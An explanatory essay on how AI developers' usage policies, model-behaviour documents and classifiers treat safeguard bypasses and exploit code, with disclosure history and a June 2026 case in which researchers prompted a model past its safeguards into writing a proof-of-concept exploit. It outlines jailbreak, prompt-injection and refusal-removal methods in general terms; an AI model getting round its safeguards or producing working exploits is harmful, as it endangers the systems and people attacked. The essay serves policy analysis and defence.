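# How AI Misuse Policy Treats Descriptions of Safeguard Bypasses and Working Exploits

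## What separates a description of a bypass from a working exploit?

AI misuse policy is the set of rules by which AI developers and governments try to stop people from using AI models to cause harm. One branch covers knowledge of how to get past the protections on an AI model or break into ordinary software. This knowledge is dual use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use it. A company needs to have a flaw explained before it can fix it, but an explanation detailed enough for a fix may also be detailed enough for an attack. Rules in this area therefore commonly distinguish between explaining a weakness and supplying something that works against it.

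The distinction between describing a bypass and providing a working exploit affects two separate decisions. A developer decides what its model may output, while what a person may publish depends on researchers, the companies whose products they study and sometimes the law. A rule that makes sense for model outputs can be quite wrong for publication.

### Jailbreaks and exploits

A general-purpose AI model can produce harmful material for much the same reason it can produce useful material, so its developer adds safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving harmful help. Rescorla (2026) describes the two main kinds in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*: training the model to decline certain requests, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Developers also monitor use and limit who gets access. Many filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that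 check requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful.

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's statement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "bypass" as a synonym. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines jailbreaks more narrowly, as attacks that the model's own user makes through prompts. It lists two related attacks separately. In prompt injection, the attacker takes advantage of the way an application mixes untrusted text, such as an incoming email, with instructions from a more trusted source, so the user may well be the victim. In fine-tuning circumvention, the attacker retrains the model until it stops refusing. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. As Rescorla points out, a user who runs such a model at home can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, which leaves few safeguards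 to get past.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

A software exploit acts on somebody's software, whereas a jailbreak acts on an AI model and yields whatever the model then produces. An exploit begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break its security. Code written to show that the flaw is exploitable is a proof of concept, and code that reliably uses the flaw to gain access or control is a working exploit. People confuse exploits with jailbreaks because a jailbroken model may produce an exploit.

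An episode in June 2026 involved both a safeguard bypass and exploit code. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The prompting method was the jailbreak, and the demonstration code was a proof of concept for an exploit. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, then, the jailbreak was real, but the code gave an attacker nothing new. That account comes from the company whose product was off the market at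 the time.

A software maker fixes a vulnerability by changing the faulty code, whereas Anthropic responded to the reported technique by training a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The company says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks are.

### How much a write-up gives away

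A write-up is a published account of a vulnerability or jailbreak, and can range from a single sentence to a complete attack. The table lists the steps in between, from least detail to most.

| Level of detail | For a software vulnerability | For a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A product has a serious flaw | A model's safeguards have a gap |
| Class | The general type of flaw | The general type of technique |
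| Cause | Which part of the program goes wrong, and why | Why the safeguards miss the request |
| Steps to reproduce | The actions that trigger the flaw | How to build the prompt, or the prompt itself |
| Proof of concept | Code that demonstrates the flaw, from a harmless crash upwards | The prompt, with an answer the model should have withheld |
| Working exploit | Code that reliably gains access or control | A prompt that reliably unlocks harmful answers |
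| Tool | A packaged program that an unskilled person can run | A script or service that applies the jailbreak automatically |

A bare statement that a flaw exists poses little risk because it gives an attacker a place to look and not much else. The risk is plain with the most developed exploits. VulDB, a vulnerability database, reserves its highest exploit grade for polished code that attackers can use without understanding the underlying flaw, though professional testers also rely on such tools.

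Most disputes concern the middle of the range, from the cause of a flaw up to the proof of concept, because the same detail there helps defenders and attackers equally. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, an essay written from the defending side, argues for releasing complete proofs of concept once everybody has had a reasonable time to patch. A "crasher" only makes the target program fail, and it is awkward to test with. A full proof of concept runs the same way each time and does something visible, so a defender can use it to check whether a flaw is still open, although a failed run does not show that the flaw is gone. The author, who builds protective measures for operating systems, admits to lacking the skill to write such code from even a detailed description, and says that many other defenders are in the same position.

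Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, takes the opposite view. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued that an administrator protects a network by installing a patch or following a workaround. Neither requires knowing how the vulnerability works, any more than taking an aspirin requires knowing how to cause a headache.

These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different readers. Culp writes about administrators, who need the fix, while the essay on proofs of concept is about engineers who design the next layer of protection and learn from seeing how real attacks work. Administrators far outnumber these engineers, but the engineers' work protects a great many people. A publication rule has to serve both groups with one document, which attackers will also read.

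The term "proof of concept" makes the distinction harder to draw because it covers a wide range of work. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues define it as a continuum from simple crash demonstrations to fully weaponised exploits. The developers they interviewed disagreed about where on that continuum a valid proof of concept begins, and one would accept only automated code that anybody can run with the same result. A rule that permits proofs of concept and forbids exploits is therefore unclear unless it specifies which proofs of concept it covers.

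The distinction between instructions and code is also less firm than it looks, because two of the scoring systems that security teams use to decide which flaws to patch first group them together. The *Exploitation* scale from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that coordinates reports of software flaws, has a level for flaws with a public proof of concept, and a well-known method of exploitation is enough to reach it. FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, maintains the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a standard that gives a flaw a lower score if nobody has exploited it and no proof-of-concept "code or instructions" are public.

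### Why jailbreaks fit the ladder badly

Even a complete explanation of a software flaw leaves the reader with work to do, because turning it into a program takes skill. Most jailbreaks, however, consist of ordinary language. If a researcher prints the full text of one, that text is at once the steps to reproduce it, a proof of concept and the working bypass, which are three rungs of the ladder. Some techniques are, as Rescorla says, surprisingly simple, and for those even a lower rung, such as a one-line account of the general idea, may be all a reader needs to start experimenting.

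The distinction between a description of a jailbreak and a working exploit does not disappear entirely. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to turn that technique into a usable attack, which the scale calls ease of weaponisation. Some jailbreaks succeed on the first or second try, while others need skilled prompting and many retries. Models may also respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions. A published prompt can also stop working, since the developer can retrain its classifiers the week after publication.

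A jailbreak causes harm only when someone uses its output, so a write-up of a jailbreak for a security task needs to be assessed on two measures: how completely it discloses the bypass, and how close the bypass brings a reader to a reliable software exploit. The Amazon finding was complete on the first measure and reached a proof of concept on the second. A vague hint at a technique that would let an attacker obtain reliable exploits for many products could well be more dangerous, yet a rule based only on level of detail would rank it as less dangerous.

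### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

The argument over whether to publish security weaknesses is older than computers. In an 1853 treatise on locks, quoted in Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, the locksmith Alfred C. Hobbs defended open discussion of the weaknesses of locks, arguing that discussion leads to invention. Not all locksmiths agreed. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, recounts how the security researcher Matt Blaze described a weakness in master-key systems that locksmiths and criminals had known about for over a century. Locksmiths, whose customers had kept buying the locks without knowing about the weakness, were furious with Blaze.

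There is still a reasonable case for secrecy. Less skilled attackers who cannot find a flaw themselves cannot exploit it until someone tells them about it, and many flaws might never be used in an attack. If the maker is already working on a repair, silence does users little harm and keeps those attackers from using the flaw. The argument assumes that attackers will not find the flaw independently and that the maker will bother to fix a flaw the public does not know about.

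The CERT Coordination Center was founded in 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, attacked the early internet. In *Vulnerability Disclosure, The Double Edged Sword*, Palella counts it among the first organisations set up to coordinate the release of information about flaws. During the 1990s, a rival practice called full disclosure grew up outside such institutions, as hackers began to publish vulnerabilities openly. Mailing lists such as BugTraq carried the details to administrators and anyone else who subscribed. According to Goerzen and Coleman in *Wearing Many Hats*, publishing openly was also one of the ways hackers won acceptance as security professionals.

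The best-known defender of full disclosure is the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues mainly from incentives. A vulnerability hurts a program's users much more than the company that sells it, so the company has little reason to spend money on a repair until the flaw becomes an embarrassment. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier writes that researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Companies started to patch only when researchers published the full details. If that history is right, announcing a flaw without details was safe partly because it had no effect.

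CERT/CC took a middle position in October 2000. Its new policy was to publish every vulnerability reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the maker had a patch ready, with exceptions for unusual cases (CERT/CC 2000). This conceded a good deal to advocates of full disclosure, but CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, the number of people who benefit from having them is small compared with the number harmed by their malicious use. The policy explicitly separated descriptions from exploits, for a reason that one could in principle check by counting.

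Culp's essay appeared a year later, after five computer worms had done damage that he put in the billions of dollars. Each worm used vulnerabilities that somebody had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Once a patch existed, Culp wanted researchers to say only which products a flaw affected, what damage an attacker could do with it and how users could protect themselves. The matching file names are good evidence that the worm writers copied, but weaker evidence that there would have been no worms without the instructions. Culp granted that clever attackers would manage without help. He also reported that patches had been available for as long as a year before the worms struck, and concluded that publishing exploits does not frighten people into patching. This is equally evidence that reporting flaws privately and releasing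 patches had not protected these users.

These disputes led to coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC presents it as a balance between disclosing everything immediately and disclosing nothing, and reads the research as showing that neither extreme serves society best. Users learn about flaws in products they depend on, and attackers do not learn of them before a repair is ready. Schneier accepts the practice but argues that it works only while full disclosure remains a credible threat, because companies hurry to fix a privately reported flaw when they expect it to be published.

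Coordinated disclosure has done more to settle when to publish a flaw than how much to publish. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities* describes 90 days as a workable default for software in most cases, and treats the debate over whether to release a flaw's details as settled. Whether to include working code is still disputed. For jailbreaks, even the timing is harder to settle, because a disclosure deadline assumes that a fix will arrive, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against them.

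### What a model may output, and what a person may publish

All of that history concerns what people publish. A researcher deciding whether to release a proof of concept knows the flaw, has usually spoken to the maker and can wait. The researcher makes the decision once, for all readers, and cannot take it back.

Deciding what a model may output differs from deciding what to publish, because the model answers one person at a time and immediately, and the developer seldom knows who is asking. For that reason, Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block exploit development for everyone until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals write exploits as part of their daily work, and that legitimate exploit work differs from harmful work in who does it and with what authorisation. A professional may therefore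 be free to publish an exploit that the model will not help to write. The classifiers are meant to allow questions about historical vulnerabilities and high-level descriptions of attacks.

In the same document, Anthropic supports responsible public disclosure of vulnerabilities because it holds that defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch itself, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. The block also helps to sustain the case for disclosure, because if any reader could give a published description to a model and get working code back, publishing the description would carry much of the risk of publishing the code.

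Publication in turn affects output rules through uplift, which is what a model's help lets a person do beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic does not want Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but in principle accepts it finding the rest. Once a researcher has published a flaw and every scanner can detect it, a model that finds the same flaw provides very little uplift.

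## What do AI developers' written rules forbid?

AI developers put their rules in two kinds of document. A usage policy binds the people who use a product, and a model-behaviour document describes how the company wants its model to respond. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this distinction between the company's usage policies and its Model Spec.

A model can fully answer a request that breaks a usage policy, such as an innocent-looking question about a server that belongs to somebody else, and it can refuse a request that breaks no rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that running into a block is not in itself a sign of a violation.

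### Permission from the owner

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on computer attacks. It added them in 2025, and its *Usage policy update* (2025) cited the growing abilities of AI agents as the reason and promised continued support for people who look for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. The current text took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of changes to companies' terms.

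Anthropic's rule on vulnerabilities depends mainly on consent. Users may not use its products to discover or exploit vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". Because the rule covers discovery, someone who uses Claude to search a stranger's website for flaws breaks it even if they never write an exploit. A tester hired by the website's owner may use Claude to develop a working exploit. In both cases, the amount of detail Claude supplies doesn't affect whether the use is allowed.

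Some other prohibitions in the same section do not mention authorisation. Users may not create or distribute malware "or other types of malicious code", or develop tools for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. Without the exemption at the end of the section, these rules would bar a tester from building imitation ransomware for a client's security drill. The exemption covers lawful security research, testing and tool development, either on systems the user owns or operates, with the owner's authorisation, or within the scope of a bug-bounty programme or disclosure policy.

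"Own or operate" covers a good deal of ordinary vulnerability research, in which a researcher installs a widely used program at home and attacks that copy without asking the company that wrote it.

The policy does not define "malicious code", so it is unclear which of the many things called a "proof of concept" the term includes. A demonstration that causes a crash probably does not count as malicious code. A packaged tool that takes over a server might, even if its author built it for testing, and it would then be allowed only if the exemption applied.

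### Malice, facilitation and bare verbs

Other companies' rules on hacking are much shorter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, deal with it in one line, which prohibits "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" and includes malicious or abusive cyber activity. The word "another's" leaves people free to attack their own machines, which is part of what Anthropic's authorisation wording allows. But a hired tester does breach another's system, and the line doesn't mention the owner's consent, so the tester has to rely on OpenAI not regarding paid, invited work as malicious.

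This OpenAI policy has no general exemption for security research. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI's rules do mention authorisation by a system's owner elsewhere. Its *Changelog* for August 2026 describes special access for approved defenders working in "explicitly authorized engagements".

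Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits compromising the security of Google's or other people's services, including by "generating or distributing content that facilitates" malware or disruption of somebody's infrastructure. This could be much broader than a ban on attacks, since a clear explanation of a flaw can facilitate an attack by someone who reads it. The clause sets no level of detail below which an explanation is safe. Google instead narrows the clause with exceptions. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company added language allowing exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses.

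Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models it released in 2024, prohibits users from creating malicious code, facilitating its creation, or doing anything else that could disable or impair a website or computer system. The last prohibition concerns effects, so it would treat two proofs of concept for the same flaw differently if one crashed its target and the other left it running.

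Some of these clauses are recent. The November 28, 2025 version of French developer Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) contained nothing specific on hacking or jailbreaks, though its general ban on illegal activity would have covered unlawful intrusion. By the end of April 2026, the company had added a clause that forbids compromising the security of Mistral AI or any third party, and gives creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities as examples. ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention* reproduces the clause. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, a September capture, indicates that the rule on compromising security was still in place.

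SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, has the sparsest wording. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to consumers, developers and businesses, with penalties up to account termination. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, listed "hacking" with stalking and phishing but did not elaborate. An outdated consumer version of xAI's *Terms of Service* listed hacking among unlawful uses, which suggests that the company did not mean invited testing.

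None of these clauses on computer attacks separates a description of a flaw from code that exploits it. The companies could write such a rule. Mistral AI's policy, for example, prohibits "detailed descriptions" of self-harm methods. For software, the companies regulate what the user is doing and to whom. This makes sense in a policy written for users, who know whether they have permission, but a model seldom has that information.

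### Bypassing the developer's own safeguards

Anthropic's policy covers jailbreaks in a separate section, on platform abuse. Users may not intentionally bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products without its prior authorisation. The policy gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The exemption for security research applies only to the section on computer systems, so it does not apply here.

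Both clauses require the system owner's permission, but this restricts research on Claude much more than research on web servers. A researcher who studies a web server can test a private copy without anyone's permission. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so researchers have no private copy to test, and the policy allows testing only with permission from the company whose safeguards they want to criticise. Bug-bounty programmes can provide that permission, on the company's terms.

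In its section on fraud and abuse, Anthropic also prohibits using its products to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms, again with no exemption for research in that section. Testing another platform with its agreement presumably doesn't count as circumvention, but readers have to infer this.

OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" without elaborating on either phrase. The second covers even failed attempts to bypass safeguards. Someone who sends a hundred known jailbreaks to a model and receives a hundred refusals hasn't circumvented any safeguards, but has carried out a safety test that OpenAI did not ask for.

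OpenAI's own policy contains a tension here. Its rules on training other models allow people to use its models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking", within the limits of those rules. A university group that measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests is both benchmarking the model and testing its safety. The policy leaves unclear which description applies. A cautious group would ask OpenAI first, which gives the company some say over who measures its safeguards.

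Mistral AI's newer clause prohibits even trying to circumvent safety filters. ConductAtlas reads this as covering attempts that never produce harmful content, and the clause's wording supports that reading. The older xAI policy was the least formal of the group. It allowed circumvention only by members of an official red team (testers who attack a system to improve it) or people with the company's "official blessing".

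Open-weight models complicate these rules because users can have their own copies. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids circumventing or removing safety measures, which on its face includes retraining the model at home until it stops refusing. Mistral AI's usage policy does not apply to its open-source models or to products running on a customer's own infrastructure. The same experiment could therefore breach Meta's policy but fall outside Mistral's, even when the risk is the same.

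| Policy | What it forbids in attacks on software | What makes it a breach | Allowance for research | Bypassing the developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities; creating or distributing malware | Mostly, lack of the owner's authorisation | Own systems, owner's permission, bug bounties | Forbidden without prior authorisation |
| OpenAI | Destroying, compromising or breaching a system | The system is another's; malice or abuse | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | Forbidden, as is unsolicited safety testing |
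| Google | Generating or distributing content | The content facilitates malware or disruption | Certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses | Forbidden to generate or distribute content that facilitates it |
| Meta (Llama 3.2) | Creating malicious code or facilitating its creation | Malicious code, or possible damage to a system | None in the clause | Forbidden to circumvent or remove, or to facilitate either |
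| Mistral AI (April 2026) | Creating malware; exploiting vulnerabilities | Security of the company or a third party | None in the clause | Forbidden to try |
| xAI (earlier version) | Hacking | The term alone | None in the clause | Forbidden without official approval |

### Does any policy forbid publishing a jailbreak?

None of these clauses explicitly forbids discussing or publishing a jailbreak. Google's comes closest because, read literally, it covers a researcher who posts the full text of a working jailbreak, which would be "distributing content that facilitates" the circumvention of safety filters. Google's example of circumvention is manipulating a model to contravene Google's policies, and the clause protects other companies' services as well as Google's.

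Two things weaken that reading. The policy governs people's interactions with generative AI in Google's products, so it applies most clearly to text produced with a Google model, and less clearly to an article written by hand about another company's chatbot. The exceptions for journalistic and academic uses would also cover many write-ups, though Google decides when they apply. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse of Google's AI products, such as attempts to get around safety protections. These checks can catch people trying to jailbreak Google's products, but they would not find a blog post describing a jailbreak.

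Meta bans facilitating circumvention, and publishing a method for removing a model's refusals makes removal easier for others. But the ban does not mention publication, so it is also unclear whether Meta would treat publishing the method as a breach.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses restrict publication indirectly. They prohibit bypassing safeguards, and a researcher usually has to perform a bypass before writing about it. An article about a jailbreak of Claude is therefore evidence that its author broke Anthropic's policy, unless the author had permission or learned the technique from someone else. Neither clause covers a journalist who explains another person's published jailbreak without trying it.

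Anthropic may warn users who break its rules, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Under OpenAI's policy, users may likewise lose access or face "other penalties". A company can close the account of a researcher who tested its model without permission, but that does not take down the researcher's article. The threat of losing access may still deter an academic whose work depends on the model.

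### GitHub's rule for exploit code

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, had to write a rule that does govern publication. In March 2021, it removed proof-of-concept attack code for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, while attackers were exploiting those flaws. Some security researchers accused GitHub of protecting its owner's product. GitHub consulted its users and revised its policy that June.

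GitHub's revised rule explicitly permits dual-use security content, including research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It prohibits using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or system outages. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use material to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses the site to deliver an exploit or malware. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the material, and removes the material only as a last resort.

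Under GitHub's rule, a complete working exploit can therefore stay online, while a less developed one may be removed if attackers are delivering it from the site. This is nearly the opposite of CERT/CC's 2000 policy, which ruled out distributing exploits. GitHub could be more permissive partly because it can watch what happens to a piece of code and restrict access if an attack begins, although it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

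An AI developer could write a similar rule for jailbreaks, permitting publication by default and asking for restraint only during active misuse, but none of the six usage policies contains one. They were written to govern customers, and they cover publication mostly by accident.

### General information and operational help

Model-behaviour documents distinguish between describing a harmful activity and equipping someone to carry it out. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), the model should not provide "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit activities or ones that could harm people or property. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk.

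OpenAI illustrates the rule with an illegal drug. The model may outline what the drug contains and why it is dangerous, but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even if the question is historical or informational. If the same rule were applied to software, a model could name a flaw's class and explain its cause, but would have to stop somewhere around the steps to reproduce it. The comparison is imperfect because defenders use exact steps to test repairs, while almost nobody needs a drug recipe for protection.

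The rule also depends on what the steps are for. In OpenAI's shoplifting example, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with it but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions for carrying them out. OpenAI admits that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but it classes the result as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the AI, and leaves it to the usage policies and possible action against the account. The Model Spec is therefore designed to let some misuse through, on the assumption that these other measures will deal with some of it.

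OpenAI treats this as a hard rule, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override with an instruction. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec for a point between the present and three months ahead, and that its production models do not yet fully follow it. The company has revised the document twice since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules described here, though the entries for both revisions mention minor edits without itemising them.

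Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to think and behave, relies more on judgement. Anthropic asks the model to weigh several factors, including whether it would be giving step-by-step instructions or general information, how severe the harm could be, how much its help adds to what is freely available, and whether it would be a direct or a distant contributor. Anthropic also asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and to choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them.

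Under its constitution, Claude must also never engage in cyber operations that have a clearly harmful offensive purpose and could cause substantial damage. This prohibition is narrow because it requires both conditions. Most requests about exploits don't appear to meet either, so Claude weighs their potential harms and benefits instead.

OpenAI's approach is easier to predict and to check from outside, because a reader can see whether an answer contains detailed steps. It can also give the wrong result when the level of detail doesn't match the danger, as with a full set of steps for exploiting a flaw that everybody patched years ago. Anthropic's list of considerations allows the model to take the patch into account, but two careful readers of the constitution could disagree about what the model should have done.

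### Material the user supplies

OpenAI's rules let the model transform or analyse restricted material that the user has pasted in, for example by translating, summarising, classifying or reformatting it. The reasoning is that somebody who already has the text gains little from a tidier version, and ordinary tools can do much of the same work.

The permission covers only material the user supplied. The model should not add new restricted content, fill in missing parts, or correct instructions intended for harmful or illicit activity. Giving a title or web address does not count as supplying the material. OpenAI rules out new restricted material even for research that seems legitimate.

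This makes it fairly clear that a model may give a plain-language summary of a published exploit write-up that a user pastes in, but may not repair code that the author deliberately left incomplete, if the code falls under the rule at all. The repair would supply exactly the part that the author held back. It is less clear whether the model may rewrite an exploit in another programming language. OpenAI's list includes translation, but its examples are putting a sentence into German and turning a directory into a spreadsheet, and moving code between languages often means solving problems that the original did not contain.

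A pasted jailbreak is also a set of instructions to a model. OpenAI's rules give quoted text and attached files no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. A user can then ask why a jailbreak works without the model obeying it. Claude's constitution also treats instructions inside documents that a user shares as information. It has no separate list of permitted transformations, so Claude should weigh a request to rework such a text as it would any other request.

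### One request under each wording

Suppose a user pastes in a public advisory about a flaw in common server software. A patch is available, and the user asks for a short program that harmlessly triggers the flaw to show whether a server is still exposed. The user does not say whose server it is.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, the answer depends on whether the server's owner has given permission. Running the program on one's own server, or on a client's with permission, falls within the exemption. Running it on a stranger's server is a violation even if it does no damage, because it discovers a vulnerability without the owner's authorisation. OpenAI's policy is probably more lenient toward someone who tests a stranger's server out of curiosity, since they have done nothing obviously malicious, and offers less assurance to a hired tester.

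Google's wording concerns the program rather than the server. Attackers could use the program to find targets, so it arguably facilitates abuse no matter who asked for it, though calling a harmless check malware would be a stretch. Meta's wording favours allowing the request as long as the check really is harmless. Mistral AI lists exploiting vulnerabilities as a way of compromising a third party's security. A client's server belongs to a third party, unlike the user's own, and the clause makes no exception for clients who have agreed. The word "hacking" in the old xAI policy doesn't settle whether the request is allowed.

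Under the model-behaviour documents, the model has to respond without information about who owns the server. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, which favours helping. But the program would be new material rather than a transformation of the advisory, and code that triggers a flaw is highly actionable. A model following the Model Spec might well explain the flaw and suggest checking the installed version instead of writing the program. Under Claude's constitution, the public advisory, the available patch and the many administrators who would send such a request all count in favour of writing it, although Anthropic's classifiers could still block it.

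If the user wrote the program without a model's help, GitHub's rule would let them publish either that program or a version that took full control of the server.

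## How do filters and verified access sort a security request?

Whether a security test breaks a developer's usage policy often depends on whether the system's owner agreed to it. A filter can't confirm that agreement from the text of a conversation, because anyone can claim to have permission. Developers therefore sort requests mainly by the kind of task, and filter less strictly for people whose identity they have checked.

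In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe how developers usually train AI systems to apply a written rule. A developer writes a detailed policy, collects example requests that show how it applies, some written by people and some by AI models, and uses them to train the main model, a separate classifier or both. Many products use both the model's own refusals and a classifier, and a developer can lift one for a trusted user while leaving the other in place.

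When a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that it trains the model's cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware, ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, hiding from security software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
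| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until it can better limit access to people it can trust |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, taking malware apart to study it, high-level descriptions, questions about historical vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from mistakes |

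The prohibited category includes some techniques that Anthropic says defenders regularly use, such as evading detection. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do, and because the techniques are often used in real attacks.

High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a client pays a tester to break into its systems. The classifier cannot distinguish an authorised tester from an intruder, so Anthropic blocks the whole category.

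The list nearly separates descriptions from exploits, but it has no entry for a detailed explanation of a recent flaw. Such an explanation is neither historical nor high-level, and it stops short of exploit development. Most disputes about write-ups arise at this middle level of detail. The list also omits requests to explain or write a jailbreak, because it covers attacks on software and networks.

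These categories depend on more than the level of detail. Anthropic counts studying malware closely as benign, even though it can produce a very detailed technical account of how the malware works. Finding a vulnerability may be low-risk or high-risk, depending on the uplift.

Anthropic warned that the classifiers might change, and its rules for later models sort some of this work differently. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It assigns activities to three levels of verified access instead of the four categories. Approved organisations can use these models for exploit development, which Fable 5's classifiers block for everyone. The programme also names fewer activities that it prohibits outright. These include denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data, but not evading detection.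 They are only examples, so a verified tester can't assume that everything else is allowed.

The programme does not list Fable among its models, so a professional whose request triggers Fable's classifiers has to switch to another Claude model to benefit from verification.

### One patched flaw, four requests

Suppose a popular server program had a serious flaw that its maker patched two years ago. A user might make four different requests about the flaw to Fable 5.

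If the user asks what the flaw was and why it mattered, the request is benign because it concerns a historical vulnerability. Asking the model to repair an old copy of the faulty code is also benign because the flaw is already known.

If the user gives the model the same code and asks it to find whatever is wrong, the request becomes low-risk dual use. Ordinary scanners detect the flaw, so the model adds little, but the classifier may still block the request. If no other widely available model could have found the flaw, the request would have been high-risk.

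Finally, the user could ask for code that exploits the flaw. That is exploit development, and the classifier should block it.

The age of the flaw affects the third request but not the fourth. Anthropic weighs vulnerability finding against what other tools can do, but the entry for exploit development has no such test. A request for an exploit that has been on public websites for two years therefore falls into the same category as a request for a new one. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay from the AI security company Irregular, suggests that a developer might instead refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older flaws that most systems should have patched. This would let defenders test their repairs, but it would also help attackers against machines that nobody has updated, of which there can be many, as the worms of 2001 showed.

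OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example with real answers. A user asks for a proof of concept for a published, patched flaw in widely used web software. With ordinary access to GPT-5.5, either a filter flags the chat or the model declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on.

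The user then asks the model to test the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, builds the attack and tests it on the local test server. In OpenAI's example, the standard model will write an exploit for verified defenders but won't run it on a live system, while for everyone else it will describe the flaw but won't write the exploit.

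### The safety margin in numbers

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Widening the safety margin reduces the misses but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users, but it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. That means it blocks 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, and lets ten harmful requests through. The classifier labels about 95% of requests correctly, but about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

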